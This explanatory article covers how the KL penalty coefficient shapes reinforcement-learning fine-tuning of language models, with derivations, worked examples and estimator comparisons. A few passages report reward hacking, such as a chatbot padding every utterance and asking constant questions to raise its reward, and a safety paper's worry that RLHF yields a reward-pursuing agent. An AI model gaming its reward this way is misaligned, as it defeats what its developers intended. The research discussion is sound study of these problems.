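# How the strength of the KL penalty affects how deeply reinforcement learning changes a language model

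## Reinforcement learning, the reference model and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning comes late in the training of most large language models. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and its developers have usually also trained it to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). During RL, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Many recipes also penalize the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model. This is called the KL penalty because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure drift, and the KL coefficient β sets its strength.

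The smaller β is, the further the trained model can move from its starting point to increase its reward. It is much less clear whether β also controls how deeply training changes the network, partly because "deeply" can mean several things.

### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response given the prompt. RL researchers call the model, seen as a distribution over responses, the policy.

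Each round of training starts with a batch of prompts. The policy samples one or more responses to each prompt, and a reward function scores each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check, such as whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. The algorithm then compares each reward with a baseline. GRPO, a common choice, computes the baseline from the rewards for responses to the same prompt. A small gradient step makes responses above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable, and the next round samples from the updated policy.

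Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL.

As Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is quite different from RL in games or robotics. The whole response usually counts as a single action with a single reward, and what the model writes doesn't determine which prompt comes next. A language model also starts RL with nearly all of its abilities already in place, whereas a game-playing agent typically starts with random weights and has no abilities to lose. RL updates the same weights that the model uses for every other prompt, so training on one kind of task can disturb behavior on another.

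### What the penalty charges for

The frozen copy is the reference model, usually the SFT model from which RL starts. With the penalty included, training tries to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the policy π samples for it, and r(x, y) is the reward. E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the divergence of the policy from the reference model π_ref, averaged over prompts. β is zero or positive.

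There are too many possible responses to list, so trainers estimate the divergence from samples. For each sampled response, they compute log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), the log of how much more probable the response has become. They multiply this log ratio by β and subtract the result from the reward. The expected value of the log ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which is never negative. A single response can still have a negative log ratio, which earns it a small bonus.

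Typical values of β are small. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set β to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and scaled the reward so that its standard deviation was 1 on the starting model's outputs. At β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable as under the reference model incurs a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation of reward.

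A toy case shows how the divergence behaves. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. If RL moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats,

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number, because KL divergence is not symmetric.

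| Policy's probability of A | Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref) | Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.69 | infinite |

The penalty uses reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses and grows large when the policy often produces something the reference almost never would. Forward KL averages over the reference's responses and grows large when the policy stops producing something the reference still does. In the last row, the policy never produces B, yet the reverse KL is only 0.69 nats. The KL penalty therefore only weakly discourages the policy from narrowing to a few of the kinds of response the reference gives. SFT, by contrast, pushes the model to cover everything in the training data, because minimizing the SFT loss amounts to minimizing a forward KL from the data to the model, as Lambert shows in *Lecture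 10*.

Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Moving A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average reward by 0.4 and incurs a penalty of 0.37β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.037. At β = 2 it is 0.74, which exceeds the gain in reward, so the policy does better to stay at 0.5 or move only part of the way to 0.9. An exact formula gives the best stopping point for every β. The penalty also depends on the reference model's starting probabilities. If the reference had given A a probability of only 0.01, reaching 0.9 would have meant a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, about ten times as much for the same final behavior.

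Real runs involve larger divergences because the log ratios add up over the tokens of a response. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats over 24 tokens in a task that rewarded cheerful continuations of a story. At that divergence, a continuation sampled from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, when the ratio is averaged on a log scale.

### Where the penalty came from

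The penalty comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes a reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to music in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used RL to teach it some rules of composition, such as staying in key and not repeating a note endlessly. They acknowledged that the rules only partly described a good melody, so to preserve what the network had learned from the data, they kept a fixed copy of the original and penalized divergence from it, with a constant c in the role of β. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing. A comparison model that learned from the rules alone drifted until its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original network, the same as if they had been picked at random from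 the 38 available options.

Text breaks down in much the same way. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from a GPT-2 model rewarded for positive sentiment, it produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The penalty was part of the task definition in their style tasks, because human labelers judged only the style and the team relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. The term does this through the two parts of its log ratio. β log π_ref rewards text that is likely under the reference model, while −β log π rewards variety, which discourages the policy from collapsing onto one response.

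A model can write fluently and still produce terrible text. In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but kept the pull toward natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so with the sign reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else, in readable prose, while the researchers were asleep.

A second purpose was to limit reward hacking, in which a policy raises its training reward without doing what the designers wanted. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on recorded conversations, with rewards for signs of human enjoyment and for asking questions. Without the penalty, a bot learned to ask a question every turn and to pad every utterance to the 30-token maximum. The penalized bots wrote plausible and rather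 cheerful sentences, and human raters gave them totals of 14.0 to 14.7 across five seven-point scales, against 11.9 for the unpenalized bot. But the unpenalized bot was a broken baseline, and the penalized bots did not beat the original pretrained model on rated quality, although they drew warmer reactions from users.

The argument for the penalty became more specific with learned reward models, which are reliable only on text similar to their training data. The penalty keeps the policy from moving far outside that range. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this reason, adds that the penalty encourages variety, and uses the SFT model as the reference. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model".

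From the start, one purpose of the penalty was to preserve old abilities. *Sequence Tutor* aimed to stop RL from overwriting what the network had learned from data. For InstructGPT, the penalty alone did not preserve these abilities well enough. RL made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the RL updates.

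Most RLHF implementations still included the penalty in 2026, according to Lambert, although many recipes for reasoning models and agents have dropped it.

### What "depth" can mean

Studies of how deeply RL changes a model measure at least three different things. One is the distance between output distributions, usually measured by KL divergence. β directly controls only this kind of change, because it is the only one that appears in the training objective. But the penalty applies only to the prompts used in training, so a policy that stays close to its reference on mathematics problems may still have moved away from it on requests for medical advice.

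Other researchers look inside the network at how far the weights have moved and in which layers, or at whether RL has altered the model's features (directions in its internal activations that track some interpretable property of the text). The KL penalty has no term for any of these changes. It influences the weights only by penalizing some outputs more than others, and many different settings of the weights can produce nearly the same outputs.

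Depth can also mean how well a learned behavior carries over to other tasks and how much further training it takes to remove it. Lambert describes a visual navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained models to give directions as compass points and then tested them on left and right. RL raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it from 80.8% to 1.3%. The experiment compares two training methods and does not isolate the effect of β. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) connects the fragility of safety training under malicious fine-tuning with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the view that alignment training mostly changes the style of a model's output and leaves its core capabilities alone. A behavior that a little malicious fine-tuning can remove is shallow in this sense, even if learning it produced a large KL divergence.

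These measures can disagree. A small adjustment along one internal direction could turn compliance into refusal, which is a large change in output. Conversely, *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) cites earlier findings that a network can reorganize itself substantially before its behavior visibly changes. *MENTIS* (2026) reports that preference training shifted the internal geometry more on safe prompts than on unsafe ones in all four architectures tested. This is more surprising, because if the training did little more than teach refusal, its internal effects should be largest on unsafe prompts, where the refusals happen. The shift may be smaller there because unsafe prompts trigger a fairly stereotyped refusal, which leaves less room for variation.

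A model's internal representations and behavior sometimes change together. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked the internal directions for selected alignment concepts as models adapted to new tasks, and found that shifts in these directions correlated strongly with changes in behavior. SFT disturbed both the directions and the behavior, while RLVR largely preserved them. The results also suggest that KL regularization limits both kinds of change, at least for the concepts studied.

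## What the coefficient does to the best possible policy

With the KL penalty included, the training objective has a single best policy for each prompt, given by a short formula. In the earlier example, where the reference was split evenly between a response with a reward of 1 and a response with a reward of 0, the best policy gives the better response a probability of 0.62 when β = 2 and 0.99995 when β = 0.1. Real runs don't reach this optimum exactly, but training moves toward it, and the formula can be used to calculate exactly how it depends on β.

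### Deriving the optimum

Take one prompt x, and suppose the policy could assign any probabilities at all to the responses. Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Factor out −β and move the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that r/β is the log of exp(r/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)])

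This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the quantity in square brackets. The only obstacle is that the bracketed quantities don't add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x) and divide by it:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Now π* is a proper distribution, and the objective becomes

J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x)

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to describe RL as minimizing a reverse KL. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so J rises only when the policy's divergence from π* shrinks. That divergence is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Any other policy's J is below the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*, a standard fact that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) also relies on.

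The derivation needs β to be above zero. With no penalty, every policy that produces only top-scoring responses is optimal, however it divides probability among them. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy also concentrates on the top-scoring responses, but it keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. As Lambert notes, RL exactly matches a reward-weighted reference model only with the penalty on, so this result doesn't cover the RLVR recipes that have dropped the penalty.

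### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the best response is also the rarest. At β = 0.2, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 12.2 and 148. Multiplying each by its reference probability gives 0.90, 1.10 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 3.48. Dividing by Z gives the optimal policy's probabilities, which are 0.259 for A, 0.315 for B and 0.426 for C.

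| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 0.5) | C (reward 1) | Mean reward | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.837 | 0.138 | 0.025 | 0.094 | 0.02 |
| 0.22 | 0.331 | 0.322 | 0.347 | 0.508 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.259 | 0.315 | 0.426 | 0.584 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 0.968 | 4.22 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.61 |

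At β = 1, the best possible policy barely differs from the reference model. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the KL divergence between them about eightyfold, but lowering it below 0.1 gains almost nothing more.

Z cancels when one optimal probability is divided by another, which leaves a simple rule for log-odds:

log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

The log-odds between two responses shift by their reward difference divided by β. In the example, C starts at odds of 1 to 90 against A. At β = 0.1, its reward advantage of 1 multiplies those odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, bringing them to 245 to 1 in C's favor.

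GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to find the β at which the preference between two responses flips. This β is the reward difference divided by the difference in log probability under the reference. For A and C, it is 1/ln 90, or about 0.22. They tested the rule in a small simulation where one good outcome had a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one had a reward of 1. The rule predicted a flip at about β = 0.13, and the trained policies switched to the rarer outcome between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

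A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, since multiplying zero by any finite number gives zero. Language models hardly ever assign exactly zero, so in practice a response can become common if its reward is high enough to make up for its low starting probability. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 makes up for a disadvantage of about 22,000 to 1. With the same reward advantage, a response that starts out a billion times less probable than its rival would still be rare at the optimum.

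### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, where a prior multiplied by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescaled to sum to 1, gives an updated belief called the posterior. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by adjusting a distribution to minimize its divergence from the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory.

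On this reading, a smaller β means stronger evidence. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 is like seeing the same evidence ten times, because exp(r/0.1) is exp(r) raised to the tenth power. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the current policy compounds the evidence in a similar way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of the safety of models that predict text, describes training with no penalty as an infinite update, in which the reward counts as absolute truth.

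The Bayesian view helps explain why maximizing reward alone is a poor way to train a text generator. If one response has the highest reward, the unpenalized optimum is to produce that response every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response. Their view also distinguishes runs that go wrong because the target distribution is bad from runs that fail to reach a good one.

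The Bayesian view of KL-penalised RL offers little help in choosing β, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that it doesn't explain the finding by Bai and colleagues (2022) that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence over an RLHF run. The formula for the optimal policy π* partly explains it. If the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy's mean reward is σ²/β higher than the reference model's, and its KL divergence from that model is σ²/(2β²). Halving β then doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the divergence, so the gain grows with the square root of the divergence. But this compares the optimal policies for different values of β, and it isn't obvious why a single training run should follow the same relationship.

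### Why even the optimum can be narrow

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the variety of the original model's text. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further, concluding that the policy cannot collapse onto a few responses because the optimal policy gives every response some probability if the reference model does.

The optimal policy can give a response a nonzero but extremely small probability. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally probable under the reference and differ in reward by only 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, the optimum makes the better response about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, so no one would ever see the worse one. This kind of narrowing is called mode collapse, and here it comes from solving the training problem correctly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats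 mode collapse as a sign that trained models have departed from the Bayesian ideal, but when β is small, the ideal itself may be collapsed.

The coefficient also affects how closely the optimal policy matches human preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF commonly uses to turn comparisons into rewards, gives A a reward advantage of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model produces both responses equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split, but at β = 0.1 it produces A 98% of the time. If the reference model instead favors B by nine to one, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces A only 14% of the time, even though most people prefer it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the KL term can pass on the reference model's bias in this way, and that in some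 cases the policy produces one response almost all the time, which the paper calls preference collapse.

Verifiable rewards behave differently because every correct response earns the same reward. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.1 solves it 99.6% of the time. But a correct method that is fifteen times as common as another under the reference model remains fifteen times as common at the optimum, whatever β is. The optimum's KL divergence from the reference also has a ceiling, which for this problem is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however small β becomes.

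GX-Chen and colleagues tried this on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run collapsed onto a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favored.

This is more collapse than the formula predicts. The optimum should keep the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a run that settled on 2 had moved away from it. The penalty was probably too weak to prevent this. If the starting model chose each number half the time, complete collapse onto one of them would reduce the objective by only β ln 2, which is about 0.0007 at β = 0.001. Random variation in which answers the policy samples could easily outweigh that. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a compatible explanation,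 in which maximizing average reward causes the collapse and the KL term only counteracts it, so the term needs careful tuning.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence instead. Training minimizes the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*), which penalizes a policy only slightly for leaving out some of the outputs the target produces. They start from a target that removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. Under a right-or-wrong reward, π* approaches this same target as β approaches zero. According to GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, though, the direction matters much less for a flexible model, because the same policy minimizes both divergences if the model can match the target exactly.

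When a model can't match the ideal target, the direction of the KL divergence matters a lot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with bigram policies, which choose each token by looking only at the one before. At β = 0.02, averaged over eight random base models, the trained policies produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time, but they had lost most of their variety, and their forward KL from the ideal target was 5.86. The bigram policy with the lowest forward KL reached 0.95, but only 43% of its outputs were valid. A large language model is far more flexible than a bigram model, so these figures show how the failure works but give little evidence of how severe it is in practice.

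Training experiments suggest that raising β is an inefficient way to recover variety. *ARMOR* (2026) varied β and measured the KL between the policy and the reference in both directions. A larger β drastically reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty measures, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. The policies still left out responses that the reference would have given. GX-Chen and colleagues instead changed the reward, adding a bonus for rarer good responses equal to β times their shortfall in log probability. With this change, many runs on the 1-or-2 task produced the two numbers almost equally often.

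### The optimum one token at a time

The optimum also has a token-level form. Let s be the text so far and a a candidate for the next token. The soft value of a is

Q(s, a) = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

where the average is over the complete responses y that the reference model would write after s and a. The optimal policy picks a with probability proportional to π_ref(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/β). Models compute token probabilities from logits, the scores they assign to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. In logits, the optimum is

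optimal logit(a) = reference logit(a) + Q(s, a)/β

plus a constant that is the same for every token and has no effect on the probabilities. The added term is an output offset, a correction to the reference model's logits that reproduces the behavior of the trained policy. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives an equivalent recursion that starts with the reward of a finished response and works backward through the tokens.

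Suppose that, of the three responses, A begins with "No" while B and C begin with "Yes". After "Yes", the reference model continues to B nine times out of ten, for an average reward of 0.55. At β = 1, the soft value of "Yes" is 0.56, close to that average. It rises to 0.78 at β = 0.1 and approaches 1, the reward of C, as β approaches zero. As the penalty weakens, the soft value therefore moves from the average reward of the reference model's continuations toward the reward of the best response still possible.

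As β falls, the offset in favor of "Yes" therefore grows faster than 1/β. "No" has a soft value of 0 at every β, so the offset rises from 0.56 at β = 1 to 7.8 at β = 0.1, a nearly fourteenfold increase for a tenfold cut in β.

The soft value also accounts for future penalties, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. At β = 0.1, the best continuation after "Yes" earns an average reward of 0.971, but favoring C so heavily incurs a further penalty of 0.196, leaving a soft value of 0.78. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses a simpler value, the expected reward if the frozen model writes the rest of the response, and adds it to that model's logits during generation. In the example this value would be 0.55 at every β.

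The offsets lose no information about the reward. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that, for a fixed reference, each token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one set of optimal values.

### Why an output offset need not be shallow

The best possible policy under a KL penalty is the old model plus a correction to its logits. This doesn't show that RL makes only a shallow change, because any change to a model can be described the same way. For any two language models with the same vocabulary, even two that different companies trained from scratch, the difference between their log probabilities is an offset that turns one model into the other. The theory gives the size of this offset for the KL-regularized optimum, Q/β, but doesn't determine how much computation a network needs to produce it.

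The offset sometimes takes very little computation. If the reward is for cheerful text, much of the offset could be a fixed bonus for cheerful words. But if the prompt asks whether a large number is prime, and the reward is 1 for the correct one-word answer, the offset must favor "yes" for some numbers and "no" for others. Computing it then means working out whether the number is prime. If the starting model can't do that, training has to build the ability somewhere in the network, even though its only effect on the output is a shift between two logits.

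A simple reward can also require a complicated token-by-token procedure. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) gives an example from linguistics, where Optimality Theory replaced elaborate step-by-step rules for generating language with direct descriptions of what those rules were apparently meant to achieve. A model that writes one token at a time has to turn the description back into steps, which may require looking ahead. The paper tested models that examine possible continuations before choosing a token, and on several tasks they outperformed ordinary Transformers with more parameters. On some tasks, however, the paper notes that the benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the continuations.

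β has some bearing on how difficult the offset is to compute. If a network already represents the soft value, dividing by a smaller β only requires a larger multiplier. But the soft value itself changes with β, and errors matter more when β is small. An error of 0.05 in the soft value shifts a token's logit by 0.05 at β = 1 and by 5 at β = 0.01. A weak pull can therefore reward more accurate computation, although nothing in the formula says which layers would do the work or how far the weights would have to move.

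Two networks might produce the same outputs even though one adds a small module to the end of the intact reference model and the other reorganizes its middle layers. A large model may not need to change at all. In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that a small aligned model and a large unaligned model can together sample from π*, provided the small model has reached its optimum. The small model drafts the text, and the large model checks it token by token.

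*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the same problem as a safety concern. RLHF might produce a model that still predicts text, but as if some condition held, such as the writer being very helpful, or it might produce an agent that pursues reward. The paper calls the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and considers it plausible but uncertain. Both kinds of model could earn a high reward, so the reward can't show which one training has produced. In one scenario, the model begins by predicting a helpful agent, and training then removes everything except that agent's core process for choosing actions. The paper suggests that a KL penalty could help by forcing the model to remain capable of general prediction.

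The penalty applies only to training prompts, so any help it gives on other prompts is indirect. Two networks could match π* perfectly on every training prompt, and so score the same on the objective, but still behave differently on other prompts. Their behavior there depends on how the changes to their weights generalize, which the formula for π* doesn't constrain.

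## Why the same coefficient can mean different strengths of pull

The formula for the optimal policy assumes that the penalty is β times the policy's exact KL divergence from the reference. In practice, training recipes differ in how they estimate that divergence and where in the algorithm they apply the estimate. Two runs with β set to 0.1 can therefore end up at very different distances from the reference.

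### Three ways to estimate the divergence

Let δ be the reference model's probability for a sampled token, divided by the policy's probability for it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compare three common estimators:

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½(log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

In the earlier example, the policy's probability of giving response A rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a true divergence of 0.37 nats. We assume here that each response is a single token.

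| Estimator | Value when the policy samples A | Value when it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

On average, k1 and k3 give the correct value and k2 is too low. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less than k1 when the two models are close. Some code modifies these estimates. AlpacaFarm, an open-source RLHF library, replaces negative values of k1 with zero, which would raise the average to 0.53 in this example.

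### Subtracting from the reward or adding to the loss

An estimator that estimates the divergence correctly can still push the policy in the wrong direction, because training uses the penalty's gradient rather than its value. The gradient has two parts because adjusting the weights changes both how often the policy produces each response and the estimate for that response.

If the code subtracts the penalty from the reward, the algorithm treats the estimate as a fixed score and makes heavily penalized responses less probable, which captures only the first part of the gradient. If the code adds the penalty to the loss, the algorithm differentiates the estimator's formula directly, which captures only the second part. With k1, the second part averages to zero, so k1 gives the correct gradient in the reward and no pull on average in the loss. With k3, both parts matter, so either placement alone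 gives a biased gradient. InstructGPT used k1 in the reward, while GRPO puts k3 in the loss.

In the example, the average pull on the log-odds of A, per unit of β, works out as follows.

| Estimator and placement | Average pull |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.20 toward the reference |
| k2 in the loss | 0.20 toward the reference |
| k3 in the loss | 0.40 toward the reference |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
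| k3 in the reward | 0.20 away from the reference |

In the last row, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model instead of toward it. The policy has already made B rare, and k3 penalizes B far more than A, so training makes B even rarer. The first two rows match because k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same average gradient when the responses come from the current policy, as Liu and colleagues prove.

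When k3 is in the loss, k3's gradient is that of the forward KL at each token, as Shah and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Training therefore solves a different problem, and the formula for the optimal policy no longer applies. If the response is a single token, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the policy settles where p(1 − p) = β(p − p_ref). Here p is the policy's probability of A, and p_ref is the reference model's.

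| Reference probability of A | β | Final probability, k1 in the reward | Final probability, k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

The two penalties have nearly the same effect when the policy stays close to the reference. Further away, k3 in the loss penalizes the policy more for making a common response less likely and much less for making a rare one more likely. If the policy makes a token 100 times as probable, the correct gradient multiplies that token's update by 4.6, while k3 in the loss multiplies it by 0.99 and can never multiply it by more than 1.

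### What happens in training

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for Qwen at the higher values of β and for Llama at every value except 0.1. A penalty with no average pull still adds noise to each update, and the noise grows with β. With four update steps per batch, Qwen also collapsed at every β.

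The other two set-ups trained stably, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions from outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Shah and colleagues attribute the advantage to the unbiased gradient. In support, they found that putting either estimator in both the reward and the loss, which also removes the bias, did better than k3 in the loss alone.

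But these comparisons hold β fixed and let the distance from the reference vary. A smaller β improved results in both set-ups, so k1 in the reward might have done better partly because it pulled the model less strongly toward the reference on these tasks. Comparing runs that reached the same KL would separate this effect from any other advantage of k1 in the reward.

Liu and colleagues also compared estimators at a fixed β, this time all in the loss. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.3% on mathematics benchmarks when trained with no penalty. At β = 0.5, it averaged 30.9% with k1 but only about 24% with k2 or k3. The k1 run had no working constraint, even though it used the same β as the other two. In a 7B model, k2 kept the policy closer to the reference than k3 did, but the score was slightly lower (29.6% against 31.4%). The extra drift with k3 is consistent with its weaker penalty on rare responses.

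### The weight missing from GRPO

Many runs take several update steps on each batch of responses, so after the first step the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. Algorithms correct for this with an importance weight, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the KL term.

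Omitting the weight matters even when the responses are fresh. The weight then equals 1, but it still has a gradient, which supplies the part that k3 in the loss leaves out. Including the weight in the two-response example lowers the average pull from 0.40 to the correct 0.20.

Zhang and colleagues built a family of corrected algorithms and tested them on competition mathematics. Their best result on AIME 2025 was 52%, against 47% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and 41% for GRPO itself. The corrected weight probably contributed little to this improvement. The new algorithms also changed the clipping rule and measured the KL against a periodically updated policy. In addition, β was only 0.0001, so a response that had become 22,000 times as probable would incur a penalty of 0.001.

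The KL term may matter more when the responses are badly outdated. Shah and colleagues also ran training asynchronously, with the model that generates responses lagging well behind the one being updated. These runs became unstable without a KL penalty. At β = 0.005, using k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized them, but the other two set-ups did not.

### What holds a policy in place when β is zero

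Setting β to zero removes only one of the things that keep a policy near its starting point. Training on the policy's own responses tends to favor nearby solutions, and most recipes also limit the size of each update.

Clipping is the most common limit. PPO (the algorithm behind InstructGPT) and GRPO stop using a batch to raise a token's probability once that probability has risen by more than about 20% since the batch was sampled. The learning rate is usually tiny too. Zhang and colleagues trained for 400 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Their optimizer moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a typical weight could shift by only about 0.0004 over the whole run.

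Low-rank adapters restrict the change in another way. They freeze the original weights and train small added matrices, which limits the forms the update to each adapted layer can take. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) ran an early test of whether such a model still needs a KL penalty. They trained adapters with 0.2% as many parameters as LLaMA 7B. Automated judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 47.5% of the time when it was trained with AlpacaFarm's version of the penalty at β = 0.02, and 48.2% of the time when it was trained with no penalty.

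But the adapters did not keep the outputs close to the reference. By step 180, the unpenalized policy's KL was about six times that of the policy trained with k1. With all penalties in the reward and the same β, the KL grew faster with k3 than with k1, as the calculation above would predict. Sun and colleagues suggest that the adapters themselves act as a regularizer, but they could not test this because they lacked the hardware to train the full model without a penalty.

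In their runs, win rates were best when the KL was between about 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, and fell sharply as training raised the KL further. Stopping early avoided this drop. It also saved computing time, because in most set-ups the win rate had stopped rising by about step 100.

### Limiting speed and limiting distance

Clipping slows the policy's movement away from its own recent version, but that version is updated along with the policy, so clipping doesn't limit the total change. If a token's probability rises by 20% per round, it can go from one in a million to near certainty in about 76 rounds. A penalty against a frozen reference, by contrast, keeps growing as the policy moves away from its starting point.

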